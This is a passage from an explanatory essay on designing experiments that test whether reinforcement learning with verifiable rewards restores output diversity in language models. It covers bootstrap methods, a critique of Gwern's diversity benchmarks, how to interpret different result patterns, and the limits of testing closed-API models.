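For one-word choices, 100 people could each answer every prompt once, to match the models' sample size. The student answers that Parikh used cover only 20 of the 96 categories. Human stories written before chatbots could come from WritingPrompts, a 2018 dataset that the Olmo study also used. For the idea prompts, new participants would need to answer in supervised sessions, to avoid the machine-written submissions that Schaeffer and colleagues suspected.

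The human figures help show how large a gain is in practice, although a gap between a hundred people and one model isn't necessarily a defect. If people name nine kinds of tree and RLVR takes a model from 2.2 to 2.4, the gain is tiny even if it is statistically significant. Human answers matter less for random numbers, where the target distribution is known exactly.

### Separating the training from the thinking

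Each finished model answers everything with thinking on and with thinking off, and so does the preference-tuned starting checkpoint. Testing the starting checkpoint both ways is essential, because a chain of thought might have added variety before any RLVR. The extra benefit of thinking that the training produced is

$$(D_{\text{after,on}}-D_{\text{after,off}})-(D_{\text{pref,on}}-D_{\text{pref,off}})$$

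Suppose the starting model gives five distinct stories in both modes, and after RLVR it gives five with thinking off and seven with thinking on. The result is $2-0=2$, so the training taught the model to use its reasoning for variety. If the starting model had already given seven with thinking on, the result would be 0. A user would get seven stories in both cases, but RLVR would have added two of them only in the first case.

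### Prompts, seeds and the bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on many random resamples of the data. Each round would draw six training seeds with replacement from a branch's six, draw prompts with replacement within each task group, and recompute the recovery ratio. The base model, the starting checkpoint and the branch must use the same drawn prompts, so that an unusually open-ended prompt affects all three. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the ratios would form the confidence interval.

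Resampling the seeds makes the conclusion apply to the training method. A million stories from one trained model would measure that model precisely but wouldn't show what a second run would produce. If recovery differs between seeds by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, six seeds give an interval of about 5 points either side of the average, which is narrow enough to tell no recovery from a recovery of 10%. A bootstrap over six seeds tends to give slightly narrow intervals, so each seed's result should also appear separately.

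The bootstrap should not resample the answers to a prompt. If it draws 16 answers with replacement from 16, an average of one pair in 16 will be the same answer twice. Those pairs have a distance of zero, so the mean pairwise distance falls by about 6%. For a base model with a mean distance of 0.32, that is a drop of 0.02, as large as the whole recovery in the worked example.

### Gwern's proposed tests

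Gwern's essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* suggests more than twenty tests of whether a model's outputs differ from one another. Gwern argues that ordinary benchmarks never penalize mode collapse because they score each text by itself. He prefers automated tests because human raters are expensive and increasingly use AI themselves. Four of the tests are most relevant to the question here.

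In Free Association, the model keeps saying whatever word comes to mind and is scored on how many different words it says and how long it goes before repeating one. The test is cheap to run, but a model can do well by working through the alphabet. It can also see its earlier words and avoid repeating them, so it might score well while writing the same list of 500 words for every user. The test would suit this experiment better if each model wrote 100 lists in separate calls and the tester compared only the opening words. The essay's version for several models, which scores how well other models predict the associations, resembles Parikh's surprisal.

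The Telephone Game has a model expand a summary into a story, summarise the story, expand that summary and so on. The score is the number of rounds before two successive stories are the same, on the theory that a collapsed model soon repeats itself. According to the essay, an exact text match should be enough, but this makes the score very sensitive to trivial randomness. If a model gives the most likely token a probability of 99.9% at every step of a 400-token story, two expansions of the same summary match 45% of the time. At 99%, they match about once in 3,000 tries. A slightly less certain model could therefore get a far better score while telling the same story in slightly different words. A model that summarises badly also scores well, since the plot drifts every round. A better version would start from 50 very different summaries and measure whether the stories resemble each other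 after ten rounds, as they would with the OpenAI model that ended every story at a wedding.

Don't Repeat Yourself puts a random seed (a number, object, name or concept) into each prompt and measures how much of the embedding space the answers cover. A model can score well by mentioning the seed once and otherwise repeating its usual plot, so the tester should compare plots instead of embeddings. Even if the plots differ, a high score shows only that the model responds to randomness from outside. The test is therefore useful alongside the story requests that contain no seed. If RLVR improves the score but answers to those requests are no more varied, the model has become better at using a seed but doesn't supply one itself.

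Same But Different summarises each story in one line, adds that line to a list of plots to avoid, and asks the model for another story. The test continues until the model repeats itself or a judge finds the quality too low. It measures how many different stories a model can produce, which neither 32 separate samples nor a single request can show. A model can easily inflate its score by changing only the setting and names, or by writing steadily more absurd stories. RLVR may also improve the score just by making the model better at following a long list of instructions. The test belongs in the experiment as a measure of how varied a model can be when asked, but it shouldn't count as evidence of unprompted variety.

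Fermi problems, another of the essay's ideas, would also fit among the checkable problems. Estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago, for example, allows many routes to one rough answer. The essay proposes discarding estimates that are more than 100 times too high or too low and scoring the variety of the rest. Because that filter is loose, a judge would also have to reject nonsensical reasoning.

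### What each pattern of results would mean

Testers should decide in advance what counts as a recovery. They could reasonably call it substantial if the whole confidence interval lies above 25%, and negligible if the whole interval lies below 10%.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Random numbers improve with thinking on; one-word choices and stories stay the same | RLVR improved randomising on request and did not restore unprompted variety |
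| Stories become more varied after plain RLVR and equally so after random rewards | Further training loosened the preference tuning; correctness played no part |
| Stories recover without a KL penalty but not with one | The model has to move away from its preference-tuned state to recover |
| Variety rises over all answers but not among acceptable ones | The model makes more varied mistakes |
| Thinking adds variety equally before and after RLVR | The chain of thought helps; the training contributed nothing |
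| Methods in mathematics narrow while stories become more varied | Narrowing stays close to the trained tasks |
| The diversity reward widens methods in mathematics but not stories | Variety does not transfer between tasks, so developers must reward it where they want it |
| Entropy rises but the base model's lost answers stay rare | The model found new variety and did not regain the old |
| Acceptable stories become more varied with thinking off, and more so than after random rewards | RLVR itself restored unprompted variety |

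The last row would be the strongest evidence for restoration, because it requires diversity to increase among good answers, without a chain of thought, and by more than it does with random rewards. If the model improved at mathematics but every recovery interval stayed below 10%, that would be good evidence against restoration for this model and this length of training. It would not settle the question for a much larger model or for months of reinforcement learning. Any extra budget would be better spent on a second model family than on a seventh seed.

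### What closed models can show

Most people use models whose weights and earlier checkpoints are private, so testers can only send prompts through an API and study the answers. They can still measure how varied the answers are as users receive them, whether the model randomises on request, and how much turning thinking on or off changes either. They can also track changes between releases by repeating a fixed set of prompts. When Parikh repeated the 31 original prompts on 41 models about three months later, the difference between the old and new pooled answers was barely larger than the difference between two random halves of the same data, so a large change after a new release would stand out.

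Some APIs also return token probabilities, which can reveal a failure without thousands of calls. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the log-probabilities of a model's top two options. A model that gave one option 70% of the time and the other 30% would have a gap of 0.85. The gap was 6.5 when the model was not told to follow this split, and it grew to 14.75 when the model was told to. For a choice among five options, they calculate that the requested spread would have required a temperature of at least about 56, but the API allowed at most 2.

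A tester can't calculate the recovery ratio without being able to sample the base model and the preference-tuned checkpoint, and neither is available. Two releases from one company may differ in size, data, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and the company may not say which of these changed. If a newer reasoning model writes more varied stories, reasoning training could have restored the diversity, but the other changes could explain the result equally well.

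Temperature settings are often ignored. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, answers stayed as varied as before for 47 of 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. A difference between two such models may come from the settings their providers chose. Hosting also affects scores. One Nemotron model scored 1.90 bits of surprisal through the API but 3.57 when Parikh ran it locally at reduced numerical precision. The experiment should compare models on the same host where possible, and should never compare a local checkpoint with one served through an API.

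Models may reason without showing it, and a low-effort setting doesn't necessarily turn reasoning off. Testers should record the number of billed tokens for every call, which can reveal hidden reasoning. They should also record failures. Some of Parikh's calls returned no answer because the model used up its token limit while reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 failed to give a usable answer in 7.8% of cases. If long chains of reasoning lead to different answers than short ones, leaving out the failures changes the measured diversity.

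Tools are a particular problem for the random-number tests because a model that can run code may call a random number generator. Its perfect scores would then not measure its own probabilities. Testers should switch tools off and check the log of each call if the provider supplies one. If a provider neither supplies a log nor lets users disable tools, an even spread of numbers shows only that the whole product can randomise.
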